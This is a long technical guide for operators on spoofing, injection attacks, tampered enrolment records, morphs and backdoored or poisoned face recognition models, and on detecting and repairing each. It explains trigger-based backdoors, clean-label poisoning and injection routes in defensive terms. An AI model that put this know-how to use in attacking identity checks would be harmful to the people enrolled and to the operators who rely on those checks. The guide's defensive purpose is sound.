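# Responding to spoofing and data poisoning in face recognition systems, and retraining the model afterwards

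## How a face recognition system works and where it can be attacked

Face recognition systems automatically compare faces in images to confirm that people are who they claim to be or to identify them. Phones use them to unlock, automated border gates to compare travellers with their passport photos, online services to check new customers through a webcam, and police investigators to search photo collections.

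Attackers attack these systems in two ways. In spoofing, the attacker shows the system a false face, such as a printed photo, a mask, or a manipulated video. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts either the images the system learned from or the stored faces it compares new ones against. Retraining the system on better data is one possible repair, but it is expensive, and whether it helps depends on which part of the system the attacker targeted.

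### One face, from camera to decision

A modern face recognition system is a chain of several programs. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, assembled twenty such chains from published designs to study attacks on complete systems, and this section uses their set-up as its example. Three of the programs are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from numerical weights adjusted on many examples instead of from hand-written rules.

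Suppose a woman stops in front of a camera at an office door. The face detector, a neural network, takes a 640 by 640 pixel image and returns a box around her face and the positions of five landmarks, including her eyes. An ordinary geometric routine then rotates and scales the face so the eyes are always at the same height, at 30% and 70% of the picture's width. This alignment removes differences unrelated to identity, such as a tilted head.

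The spoof detector runs next. This network produces a liveness score, which estimates whether a live person is in front of the camera. Standards bodies call this task presentation attack detection, or PAD. If the score is too low, the system rejects the woman without comparing her face with anybody's.

If she passes, the recognition model (many papers say "feature extractor") converts a crop of 112 by 112 pixels into a list of 512 numbers. This list is her embedding. Two photos of one person should give similar lists, and photos of two different people dissimilar ones. A common measure of the likeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings drawn as arrows in a space of 512 dimensions:

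cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. The value runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means both arrows point the same way. For example, the made-up two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0.

In the last step, the system declares two faces the same person if their similarity score reaches the match threshold. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats this threshold as a policy that the system's owner sets. A threshold applies to only one model, because scores from different models share no common scale. Grother ran two photos of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through several commercial algorithms. One recent product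 gave the pair a score of 6803.72 and another gave it 0.4118, and both scores were strong matches.

The comparison works only if the woman has enrolled. At enrolment the operator takes a photo of her, or accepts one that she supplies, runs it through the chain and stores the resulting embedding under her name. The stored embedding is her template, and all the templates together form the gallery. In one-to-one verification she claims an identity, for instance with a badge or a passport, and the system compares her face with the single reference for that identity. In one-to-many identification the system searches the whole gallery without her claiming an identity.

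Operators run such searches in two modes. For an investigation, Grother explains, the threshold can be zero, so the system returns a fixed number of candidates, say eight, however poor their scores, and a human reviewer decides. In what he calls "lights out" identification, the system returns only candidates above a threshold and nobody checks them, so an attacker only has to defeat the software.

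### Why the training set and the gallery are separate assets

Current face recognition models convert each photo into an embedding, a point in a space where photos of the same person lie close together. The network learns to do this from labelled photos of thousands of people. Its training objective, a "large margin loss", penalises it unless each person's embeddings are close together and clearly separated from everyone else's. After training, the embeddings also cluster by person for people who weren't in the training set. A classifier with one output for each known person, by contrast, can name only the people it was trained on, so a company would have to retrain it for every new employee.

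This is called open-set recognition. Le Roux and colleagues criticise much of the earlier research on attacks for testing closed classifiers instead, so older findings that an attack or defence works on "face recognition" may come from closed classifiers.

The operator therefore has two collections of faces to look after. The training set contains mostly images of people who will never use the system, often comes from an outside supplier, and is not used after the weights are fixed. The gallery contains templates of the people the operator wants to recognise, and it can change every day without changing the weights. An attacker can corrupt either collection and leave the other intact. The operator cannot repair a corrupted model by deleting bad templates, or find bad templates by training a new model.

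A retrained model produces different templates from the same faces, so the operator generally has to recompute every template from the stored enrolment photos. If one of those photos is fraudulent, the new template will be fraudulent too.

### Error rates

NIST defines the false match rate (FMR) as the proportion of comparisons between images of different people that score at or above the threshold. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the proportion of comparisons between images of the same person that score below it. Some papers call these rates the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate. Testers estimate both by running many comparisons between images whose identities they know.

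Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR, so either rate means little without the other. NIST's public test of one-to-one algorithms, which has more than 350 entries, uses a default FMR of 1 in a million. According to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, an algorithm from the company Iris ID ranked 112th in one category of border photos, with an FNMR of 0.0108 at that setting, which means it wrongly rejected about one in 93 genuine comparisons.

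Searching a gallery multiplies the opportunities for a false match. Take, as an illustration, an FMR of 1 in 100,000 and a gallery of 100,000 people. A search for someone who is not enrolled involves 100,000 comparisons with strangers, so on average it returns about one false match. An average of one does not mean one every time, though. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the chance of at least one false match, the false positive identification rate (FPIR), as

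FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

where N is the number of templates. With the figures above the result is about 0.63: some 63% of such searches return one or more wrong people, and 37% return nobody. To bring the share down to about 1%, the owner would need a threshold at which the FMR is 1 in 10 million. The formula assumes that the system searches by making N separate comparisons. Most algorithms do, but NIST notes a significant minority that do not, and some of these keep the FPIR constant as the gallery grows.

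The false match rate (FMR) also varies between demographic groups. Grother reports results for one algorithm at a fixed threshold with a nominal FMR of about 1 in 33,000. Among men aged 20 to 35, the measured rate was about 1 in 24,000 for pairs born in Poland and about 1 in 1,550 for pairs born in Ghana. He also warns that faces only a few dozen pixels across can produce high similarity scores against strangers' faces, and advises operators not to run such images through the model.

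The larger limitation for security work is that testers measure these rates by comparing ordinary photos of different people, none of whom is trying to fool the system with a mask or a prearranged pattern. A system can have an excellent FMR and still let in anyone who holds up a good printed photo of an enrolled user. Spoof detectors therefore have their own error rates. APCER is the share of presentation attacks that the detector accepts as genuine, and BPCER is the share of genuine presentations that it rejects as attacks.

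### False faces at the camera and in the data stream

The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-1 lists nine points at which someone can attack a running biometric system, and *Presentation Attack Detection Methods for Face Recognition Systems* (Ramachandra and Busch, 2017) describes them in order. The attacker can present a false face to the sensor, replace the captured image, alter the feature extractor, replace the extracted features, override the comparison program, replace a stored template, change a template in transit, corrupt the comparison score, or override the final decision. Presenting a false face is the only one of these attacks that needs no access to the inside of the system, which is a large part of why it has drawn so much research.

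That attack is called a presentation attack. The attacker puts something in front of the camera to interfere with recognition, usually a printed photo, a photo or video replayed on a screen, or a three-dimensional mask. The attacker may want to impersonate someone else or to avoid being recognised, as when someone on a watchlist wears a disguise so that the search finds no match. Ramachandra and Busch describe a young traveller from Hong Kong who wore a silicone mask of an old man to get past border control and board a plane to Canada.

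Faces are unusually easy to copy. Grother contrasts faces with fingerprints and irises, which an attacker can copy only from a restricted database, a mark left on a surface or a difficult close-range photograph. A usable picture of a face is often available on a company website or someone's wedding page.

In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the camera's data with other images or video before the recognition model analyses it, without showing anything false to the camera itself. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), an early working draft of an international standard, gives the example of a virtual webcam, which is software that imitates a camera. The software feeds a remote identity check a deepfake, a synthetic video with the victim's face on the attacker's head. Remote checks are vulnerable because the camera and the phone or computer behind it belong to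 the person being checked.

The draft distinguishes the injection method, which is the way into the data path, from the injection instrument, which is the false image or video. An operator can defend against the method by checking that the video comes from a physical camera, and against the instrument by using a deepfake detector. Because the problem involves both biometrics and computer security, ISO set up a joint working group from both fields, as Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* reported. The European specification, CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), leaves the testing of presentation attacks to the ISO/IEC 30107 series, so passing an injection test does not show buyers that a product can recognise a mask.

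### Tampered enrolment records

An attacker who can write to the gallery can replace the template stored under an authorised person's name with one computed from the attacker's own face. The attacker can then come to the door undisguised and doesn't have to fool the camera, because the system correctly matches the attacker's face to the stored template.

Attackers can also exploit enrolment without breaking into the database. Some passport offices accept photos from applicants, and Grother describes how an attacker and an accomplice can exploit this with a morph, a single image blended from both their faces. The accomplice applies for the passport and receives a genuine document with a picture that resembles them both. An insider can also enrol while wearing a pattern designed so that other people who wear it later match the insider's template. Le Roux and colleagues tested one such pattern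 on unmodified recognition models. It produced false matches even though its designers had optimised it on different models, so changing the model does not reliably protect against it.

### Poisoned training data

The nine attack points apply to a system in operation. Data poisoning happens earlier, during training, and Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, stress that its effects persist wherever the model is used. Attackers can poison the data because developers gather training sets from public collections, web pages and outside vendors, and these sets are too large for anyone to inspect every picture.

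Some attackers poison the training data to make the model less accurate for everyone, and ordinary testing on trustworthy images has a fair chance of exposing the fault. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, such as a pair of glasses or a sticky note. In experiments by Le Roux and colleagues, backdoored recognition models were about as accurate on clean photos as untouched ones. Researchers therefore measure a backdoor separately, by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the result the attacker wants. Zhao and colleagues also describe targeted attacks, which need no trigger and make the model fail on chosen individuals or groups.

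Poisoning attacks differ, too, in what they do to the labels. Write a training example as a pair (x, y), where x is the image and y its label. Le Roux and colleagues describe poisoning as a replacement of some share of these pairs, the poisoning rate, with

(x, y) → (T(x), A(y))

where T changes the image and A changes the label. With changed labels, photos of various people might carry the trigger and all bear one person's name, and a reviewer who compares faces with names could catch the mismatch. In a clean-label attack, A does nothing. The trigger appears only on photos of the person whom the label correctly names, and a check of the labels finds no error. Some attacks change labels alone and leave every image as it was.

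Each component uses a different kind of label. The recognition model's labels are identities, the spoof detector's are "live" or "spoof", and the face detector's are the positions of the bounding box and landmarks. Le Roux and colleagues found that a backdoor in any one of the three can be enough to compromise the whole chain. The operator therefore needs to know which model the attacker reached to decide what to retrain.

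A backdoor in the recognition model can also leave traces in both the training data and the gallery. In the main scenario that Le Roux and colleagues studied, the poisoned model gives everyone who wears the trigger nearly the same embedding. To exploit this, an accomplice must first enrol wearing the trigger, and anyone who wears it afterwards matches the accomplice. Retraining on clean data removes the learned behaviour, but the accomplice's record stays in the gallery until someone deletes it.

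### What retraining can and cannot repair

Retraining changes the model's weights, so it repairs faults that came from the training data, provided the poisoned images are removed before training starts. It does not stop a virtual camera, which injects video before the data reach the recognition model, and a better model will recognise the victim's face in that video even more reliably. With a fraudulent template, the fault is in the stored record rather than in the comparison. If the attacker changed only the stored numbers, the operator can fix the fault by recomputing the template from a verified photo of the right person, which works just as well with the old model.

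| Attack | What the attacker alters | What remains after the attacker leaves | Can retraining repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation attack | The scene in front of the camera | Wrongly accepted sessions; a false template if the attack took place at enrolment | Not by retraining the recognition model. Retraining the spoof detector may help against similar fakes |
| Injection attack, such as a virtual camera | The image data between the camera and the recognition model | Wrongly accepted sessions, and an open data path until the operator closes it | No. The operator has to secure the capture path; a retrained deepfake detector can only supplement this |
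| Replaced template | A record in the gallery | A fraudulent template that works at every visit | No. The operator has to find the record and enrol the right person again |
| Fraudulent enrolment photo, such as a morph | The image from which the system computes the template | The photo and its template | No. A new model computes a new template from the same photo |
| Poisoning that damages overall accuracy | Training images, labels or both | Poisoned data and a less accurate model | Yes, once the poisoned data are out of the training set |
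| Backdoor in the recognition model | Training images, usually with a trigger, and sometimes their labels | Poisoned data, a backdoored model and possibly an accomplice's template | Yes for the model, if the new training data are clean. The operator must delete the template separately |
| Backdoor in the face detector or spoof detector | The training data of that component | Poisoned data and a backdoored component | Only by retraining that component on clean data; a new recognition model leaves the backdoor in place |

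## Detecting spoofing at the camera and in the data stream

Retraining the recognition model does not stop spoofing, so the operator must detect it during each session, using spoof detectors for false faces and separate checks for injected video.

### What a spoof detector measures

Most software detectors start by analysing texture. Printed paper has ink dots and no pores, and a screen filmed by another camera often shows wavy bands because the pixel grids of the screen and the camera do not line up. Boulkenafet (2017) reported that all thirteen teams in a 2017 competition for phone cameras relied on features extracted from the face or its background, and none used physiological signs of life. The patterns such detectors learn depend on the printers, screens and cameras in the training images, so the organisers tested the entries on unfamiliar cameras, fakes and lighting, where most earlier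 methods had done poorly. An attacker could also poison the detector through its training images.

Reflection is a second cue, because skin scatters part of the light beneath its surface, while glossy paper and glass reflect it in bright patches. A phone screen gives off almost no near-infrared light, so a near-infrared camera records a dark rectangle where the face should be.

Measuring depth exposes flat fakes, because a real nose is nearer to the camera than the ears are. Some devices do this with a time-of-flight sensor, which times how long light takes to bounce back. A three-dimensional mask passes this check because it has real depth.

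Motion-based detectors analyse blinking and small head movements. When a real head turns, the parts nearer the camera shift further across the picture than the more distant parts, whereas a photo moves as one sheet. A replayed video contains real blinking, so some systems also request a movement chosen on the spot, such as turning the head to the left. An ordinary recording will not show the requested movement, but a person in a mask can make it, so good products combine several cues.

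### Passive, active and sensor-based detectors

A passive detector analyses an image or video without asking the user to do anything. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) gives the example of a passport photo taken in a shop with an ordinary camera. The passport office receives only the picture, so it can use only a passive detector.

Active detectors prompt the user to blink or turn their head, then check the response in real time. This takes longer, and some genuine users fail because they misunderstand the instruction.

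Sensor-based detectors use extra hardware, such as near-infrared lamps or depth sensors. They suit an office door or a border gate, where the operator chooses the equipment. An online bank has to accept whatever camera its customers own, so it usually depends on passive or active detection software.

### NIST's test of passive detectors

Ngan and colleagues tested 82 prototype algorithms from 45 developers in early 2023. They ran every algorithm on the same stored pictures, about 20,000 of attacks and 21,000 of genuine faces. All the algorithms were designed to detect impersonation, and 27 were also designed to detect evasion, in which a person hides their own identity.

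A detector's two error rates trade off against each other, as the FMR and FNMR do, so NIST reported two results for each algorithm. The first is the share of attacks that got through (APCER) when the threshold was set to reject 1% of genuine images. The second is the share of genuine images that were rejected (BPCER) when the threshold was set to let 1% of attacks through. The table gives the best result for each kind of impersonation, often from a different algorithm in each row. NIST kept some attack types secret to discourage developers from tuning their products to them.

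| Attack in the NIST test | Best APCER with BPCER at 1% | Best BPCER with APCER at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Photo or screen, with its edges and the attacker's hands visible | 0% | 0.01% |
| The same attack, zoomed in so that edges and hands are out of view | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 20% |

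Even the best algorithm had to reject one genuine image in five to stop 99% of the type 4 attacks. Zooming in on the photos raised the error rates of all the algorithms, in some cases considerably, which suggests that some had learned to recognise the edge of a sheet of paper or the fingers holding it. An operator who tests a product by holding up a printed photo at arm's length may therefore overestimate how well it detects spoofing.

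Evasion was generally harder to detect than impersonation. With BPCER at 1%, the lowest miss rate was 5% for silicone masks and 62% for type 4. An operator who searches faces against a watchlist should ask for evasion results, since an algorithm with a low error rate on impersonation may not have a low one on evasion.

When Ngan and colleagues added together the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms, the combined score outperformed the best single algorithm on every kind of impersonation and most kinds of evasion. Many algorithms also did better with video than with a single still image, though the gain varied a lot.

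The test is three years old, and all its attacks came from public descriptions, so developers could have prepared for them. Some samples were small, such as the 207 images of silicone masks. The test also left out active detectors, special sensors and injection attacks.

### The Remote Identity Validation Rally

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested newer products at its Maryland Test Facility during its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. Paravision (2026), a company that took part, describes a test of 12 passive and 6 active systems with 645 volunteers, using an iPhone 14, a Samsung Galaxy S22 and a Google Pixel 7. Class A attacks were cheap, such as printouts and screen replays. Class B included masks and cut-out photos, and class C needed specialised hardware or more money.

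DHS set a minimum threshold and a stricter goal for each measure. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reported that only two of the eighteen systems met every threshold. Paravision's passive system had an APCER of 1.7% and a BPCER below 0.5%. An active system from Idemia Public Security had an APCER of 3.3% and a BPCER of 4.8%, just under the 5% limit.

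Eight of the twelve passive systems were good enough at letting genuine users through, but only Paravision's was good enough at stopping attacks. Of the six active systems, three were good enough at stopping attacks and two at letting genuine users through. Part of the difference between the two types may come from where vendors set their thresholds rather than from the technology. Identy.io's active system stopped every attack in the test but turned away 6% of genuine users. Its security result was the best of all eighteen systems, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*.

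The published APCER is a worst case. Incode, another participant, explains that DHS took the attack class in which a system did worst and, within it, the kind of attack that fooled the system most often. A system that accepted no fakes of three kinds and 13% of a fourth would have a published APCER of 13%. This makes Paravision's 1.7% more impressive. Paravision puts the next-best passive system at eight times its own figure, or about 14%, but buyers can't tell from that number whether the system is weak against cheap printouts or expensive masks, so they should ask for the results by attack class.

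DHS timed passive and active systems differently, so the results are not directly comparable. For passive systems it measured only the time the software took to run, while for active systems it measured the whole transaction, including the user's part. Paravision compares these two kinds of measurement when it calls its system about ten times faster than the best active one, at 2.3 seconds against 23.

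DHS published the results under code names, so the named results come from companies that chose to identify themselves. Accounts conflict on how many systems met the goal for BPCER. Biometric Update's first article and Paravision both count three, whereas Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* names Paravision as the only one. Paravision also says DHS found higher error rates among older users in some active systems, but gives no figures.

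Results varied even more in an earlier DHS test with 661 volunteers. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*, while one system missed 88% of screen and printout attacks. The median miss rate for those attacks was 2%, so a buyer who knew only the median could still have chosen the system that missed 88%.

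When an operator combines a spoof detector with other checks, some loss of genuine users is unavoidable because errors accumulate across the checks. For example, three independent checks that each accept 97% of genuine users would together accept only 91%. SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) reports that DHS evaluated 3,024 combinations of spoof detection, face recognition and document checking. The median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users, and fewer than 1% of the combinations met the targets for both security and convenience. SAIC, whose laboratory runs such tests for DHS, also promotes its testing services in the publication.

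### How phones and lighting change the error rate

A detector that works well in a test laboratory may reject many genuine users in a dark room. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine commercial passive detectors and 634 volunteers, using the same three phone models as the Rally. It compared three situations: office lighting with a staff member guiding the volunteer, near darkness (0 to 20 lux) with the same guidance, and a well-lit setting in which an app took the picture automatically.

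The vendors had configured their systems to reject about 1% of genuine users. Howard and colleagues found that seven of the nine systems kept the rate below 3% on all three phones in office lighting, four did so with automatic capture, and only one did so in near darkness. One system rejected nobody in office light, but in near darkness it rejected 66% of users on the iPhone, 38% on the Pixel and 4% on the Samsung.

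The study's statistical model estimates a typical BPCER of 1.4% in office light, 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light. The phone affected the error rate almost as much as the vendor. The study included no attacks, so it does not show whether low light also helps attackers directly.

Poor light may help attackers indirectly. If thousands of customers complain that they cannot get in at night, the operator will be tempted to relax the threshold for everyone. Howard and colleagues warn that this weakens attack detection even in good light. Asking the customer to turn on a lamp and try again is safer.

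### Where injected data enters

Everything so far assumes that the detector receives what the camera recorded. In an injection attack, it receives false data instead. Chris Allgrove of the testing company Ingenium Biometrics described three entry points for this data in Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026). The data can enter through the camera feed, inside the app or device, or on the way from the app to the server, and each point needs its own checks.

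| Where false data enters | Examples | Main checks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera feed | Virtual camera, external video capture card, phone emulator | Camera and emulator signals, device integrity, random light patterns | The false device can imitate the properties of a real one |
| Inside the app or device | Function hooking, in which altered code hands the app a different image | App and device integrity, random light patterns | The attacker may also alter the code that performs the check |
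| Between app and server | Man-in-the-middle attack, which swaps the data in transit | Signed capture | The signature is valid if the app received false images in the first place |

A device integrity check requires the phone to provide evidence that its operating system and the app are unmodified. Either protected hardware in the phone or a service run by the phone's maker signs this evidence, and the operator's server verifies the signature. Web browsers on ordinary computers provide much weaker evidence, so operators often steer high-risk customers from the website to a phone app.

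Signed capture protects images in transit. The server sends the app a single-use random number. The app takes the picture, then signs the picture and the number with a secret key held in the phone's protected hardware. If someone changes the picture on the way, the signature will not match, and if someone sends an old recording, the number will be wrong. Signed capture cannot detect a virtual camera, though, because the app signs whatever pictures it receives.

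Detection software finds virtual cameras and emulators by looking for inconsistencies. A webcam's reported name may belong to a known video program, or a supposed phone may have no working motion sensor. The phone's frames may also arrive at perfectly regular intervals, or in a resolution that its model does not support. Attackers can falsify many of these details, so these checks work best in combination. In Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance* (2026), Allgrove says that emulators mostly fail against current injection detection, and that most injection attacks target Android devices, although Apple devices are not immune.

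Stephanie Schuckers, who directs the biometrics research centre CITeR, described a method that checks the video for reflections of random light patterns. The phone's screen shows a series of shapes in random order, and the software checks that the user's eye reflects them in the same order. A deepfake prepared in advance will contain the wrong reflections, so the attacker would have to generate the right ones in real time. This makes an attack harder whether the false video is shown to the camera or inserted into the data stream. Schuckers presented the method as one of several that appear effective, but Biometric Update gives no error rates for it.

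Operators can also use a deepfake detector, which analyses the injected video for signs of manipulation. Schuckers's laboratory found that one face-swapping app produced a video in which every frame matched the target person, while another app's video looked convincing at a glance but had no matching frames. She also found that in most benchmark datasets for training detectors, the fakes did not match the person they were meant to imitate. A detector that scores well on these datasets has mostly caught fakes that the recognition model would have rejected anyway.

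Allgrove calls spoof detection at the camera fairly mature and says injection is the industry's main fear in 2026. The Rally supports the first claim only for the best products. Allgrove also says vendors disagree about which parts of the data path they are responsible for. The operator should therefore draw the whole path from camera to decision and ask each supplier, in writing, which part it protects.

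### What the standards and certificates test

Laboratories test spoof detectors under ISO/IEC 30107-3, which defines APCER and BPCER and sets out how to measure and report them. The standard does not set a pass mark, so a claim of conformance means little until the buyer knows which fakes the laboratory used and how many got through. Incode, for instance, reports zero errors of either kind in a Level 3 test that the laboratory iBeta ran with very realistic masks, a few months after Incode's imperfect result in the Rally. Incode had improved its models between the two tests and the attacks differed, so neither result replaces the other.

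The current specification for detecting injection attacks is the European CEN/TS 18099. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reports that iBeta now offers tests against it at up to Level 3. According to iProov (2026), a vendor whose own product had a BPCER of 1.3%, a system can reject up to 15% of genuine users and still pass under the specification. That is three times the threshold in the Rally.

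ISO/IEC list the international counterpart, ISO/IEC 25456, as a working draft whose comment period has closed, and iBeta expects publication in 2027. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reported that the standard will probably weight attacks by their complexity. The draft excludes evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms such as secure hardware, so an operator who relies on signed capture will need separate evidence that the signing is sound.

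The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards, certifies complete products. Its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) cover two programmes, one for biometric components in sign-in devices and one for remote identity checks by face. Certification for remote checks involves at least 10,000 test verifications and includes matching selfies with identity documents, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance launches comprehensive selfie biometric IDV certification program*. An earlier edition, *Biometrics Requirements* (2024), already had a clause on injection for the remote programme.

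FIDO measures resistance to spoofing with the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), the share of impersonation attempts that both pass the spoof detector and match the victim. For example, if a detector accepts 5% of masks and 60% of those also match, the IAPAR is 3%. One product's IAPAR is not comparable with another's APCER, because the APCER also counts masks that fool the detector but don't match anyone.

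Version 5.0 of FIDO's requirements, for 2026, brings certification closer to NIST's digital identity guidelines. Schuckers described two changes, more test subjects at Level 2 and stricter limits on false acceptance and false rejection. Both concern the accuracy of face matching, and Biometric Update mentions no new limit for spoofing.

### Why most alerts are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose, as an illustration, that a service handles 1,000,000 sessions and 0.1% of them are attacks. That makes 1,000 attacks and 999,000 genuine sessions. With an APCER of 5%, the detector catches 950 attacks and misses 50. With a BPCER of 3%, it also flags 29,970 genuine sessions. The total is 30,920 alerts, and the share that are real is

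950 / (950 + 29,970) ≈ 3.1%

The same calculation with error rates from the Rally gives very different workloads. It optimistically assumes that the products would perform as well in service as in the test, and pessimistically assumes that every attack is of the kind they miss most often.

| Detector | APCER | BPCER | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
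|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 5% | 3% | 950 | 50 | 29,970 | 3.1% |
| Paravision, passive | 1.7% | 0.5% | 983 | 17 | 4,995 | 16.4% |
| Idemia, active | 3.3% | 4.8% | 967 | 33 | 47,952 | 2.0% |
| Identy.io, active | 0% | 6% | 1,000 | 0 | 59,940 | 1.6% |

The detector that stopped every attack produces the alerts least likely to be real, because BPCER applies to the 999,000 genuine sessions and APCER only to the 1,000 attacks. When attacks are this rare, a small reduction in BPCER saves reviewers more work than any improvement in APCER. But if attacks rise to 1% of sessions during an attack campaign, 24% of the alerts in the invented example are real.

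Sending all 30,920 alerts to human reviewers would be a mistake. At three minutes per alert, the reviews would take about 1,550 hours. Reviewers would see about 32 genuine customers for every attacker and would soon expect each case to be harmless. If they wrongly cleared one attacker in ten, they would let in 95, nearly twice as many as the detector missed. Reviewers should therefore have evidence besides the picture that triggered the alert, and should not be able to clear a session on that picture alone.

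A second automatic check can shrink the queue first. The service could ask flagged users to move into better light and try again with a different kind of detector. If this detector had the same error rates and made its errors independently, about 900 attacks and 900 genuine users would remain, so half of the alerts would be real. However, about 48 of the attacks caught earlier would now get through. The errors will not be independent, because a user whose phone triggers false alerts still has that phone on the second try, so more than 900 genuine users would remain in the queue.

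Reviewing alerts does not find the 50 missed attacks, because they are among the 969,080 accepted sessions. That is about one attack in every 19,400 sessions, so a random audit of 1,000 accepted sessions would have a 5% chance of including at least one. The operator has to compare sessions with one another to find these attacks.

### What to log and watch

For each session, the operator should record the spoof and match scores, the thresholds and model versions in use, the result of every injection check and the final decision. The log should also include the phone model, app version, device identifier, approximate location, lighting and number of earlier attempts. Reviewers' verdicts should be logged too, because they are needed to calculate the share of alerts that are real. Embeddings are biometric data, so the operator should encrypt them and delete them after a fixed period.

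The distribution of spoof scores often changes before anyone reports fraud. If accepted sessions begin to cluster just above the threshold, someone may be adjusting a fake until it passes. The results of Howard and colleagues suggest that a new phone model or a software update can cause a similar shift, so the operator should plot scores separately for each phone model and app version. A shift across all users of one phone model is probably technical, while a cluster within a few devices or accounts deserves investigation.

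If the APCER is 5% and attempts are independent, an attacker has a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 40% chance in ten. Real attempts are not independent, because a mask that passes once will probably pass again, but a limit on retries is still necessary. FIDO's requirements include one. The operator should count attempts by device as well as by account, since an attacker can spread them over many accounts. Genuine users also need retries. In the study by Howard and colleagues, the phone that did worst in the dark had a rejection rate of 66%, so about 29% of users would fail three times in a row if attempts were independent.

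One device used by many people is suspicious when the service expects one customer per phone, but families share tablets, and shops and libraries offer public computers. Nearly identical frames or the same background in sessions under different names are a stronger sign of an attack, because an attacker may reuse an injected video with a new face.

Mismatched locations are weak evidence of spoofing by themselves. A customer whose network address, phone clock and identity document point to three different countries may be travelling or using a VPN. A sudden group of such sessions with the same phone model and the same route into the service is stronger evidence.

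These signals are useful mainly for ranking alerts. Suppose, again as an illustration, that 40% of attacks but only 2% of genuine sessions come from a device already used under several names, and that this is independent of the spoof detector's errors. Among the 30,920 alerts, the signal would pick out 380 attacks and about 600 false alarms. About 39% of this smaller group would be real attacks, so reviewers should start there. Among the accepted sessions, it would pick out 20 attacks and about 19,400 genuine users, which is too many to review. Finding missed attacks requires a signal that is rarer among genuine users, or several signals combined.

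One face enrolled under several names can be a sign of fraud. To detect this, the system compares each new customer's embedding with the whole gallery and reports any close match under another name. False matches increase with gallery size, so a search of a million templates needs a false match rate (FMR) of about 1 in 100 million to keep wrong matches to 1% of honest new customers. Even at that rate, the search will return identical twins and customers who enrolled twice. A reviewer should compare the original photos, documents and devices behind both records before blocking anyone, because the older record may be the fraudulent one.

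## Detecting tampered enrolment records and backdoored models

A spoof detector cannot catch an attacker whose own face matches the stored template. Once someone has tampered with the gallery or planted a backdoor in a model, a fraudulent session can involve a live person, an ordinary phone and a high match score, so the operator has to examine the records and the models directly. The gallery is easier to start with because the operator holds the photos, templates and logs, whereas a purchased model may come without its training images.

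### Why a morph matches two people

A morph, which is a photo blended from two people's faces, can match both of them because the match threshold leaves some room around each template. Suppose a system matches two embeddings if the angle between them is at most 45 degrees, which is a cosine similarity of at least about 0.71. Two people whose embeddings are 80 degrees apart do not match each other. If the morph's embedding is halfway between theirs, it is 40 degrees from each, so both people match it. A threshold of 35 degrees would prevent both matches, but the system would also reject more genuine users.

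A single-image morph detector examines the submitted photo for traces of blending, such as a faint second outline around the eyes. A differential detector compares the submitted photo with another one taken under supervision. In the illustration, a fresh photo of the accomplice might be 20 degrees from a genuine enrolment photo but about 40 degrees from the morph. NIST's 2025 guidance on morph detection covers both methods. An office that has only the submitted photo must use the single-image method, which is less dependable because a detector trained on morphs from one blending program may miss those from another.

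If staff take the enrolment photo themselves, customers cannot submit a morphed one. In existing records, if a customer's visits always score just above the match threshold, the enrolment photo may be a morph. More often it is old or badly lit, but a new supervised photo solves the problem in either case.

### Enrolment with a trigger

The main backdoor against recognition models works only after an accomplice has enrolled wearing the trigger. Le Roux and colleagues also tried to build one that needs no accomplice, by training models to place any face with the trigger close to everybody else's. Its attack success rate was about 15% at best, and about 9% with a patch small enough to wear. The attacks that worked well therefore left a record in the gallery that was made with the trigger in view.

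Staff can prevent much of this by photographing bare faces, without patterned masks, stickers or unusual glasses. An auditor reviewing old photos should check both the full picture and the aligned crop that the recognition model received, because one of the backdoors makes the face detector mistake a printed pattern for a face. The full photo may then show an ordinary person holding a sheet of paper, while the crop contains only the pattern.

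Some triggers are faint stripes across the whole face. These are hard to produce on a real face, but someone who uploads an enrolment photo can add them with image-editing software. This is another reason to take the photo in person.

### Templates that update themselves

Some systems adjust a template after each successful match so that it keeps up with ageing, a new beard or different glasses. No one reviews these updates, so an attacker can use them to move the template step by step.

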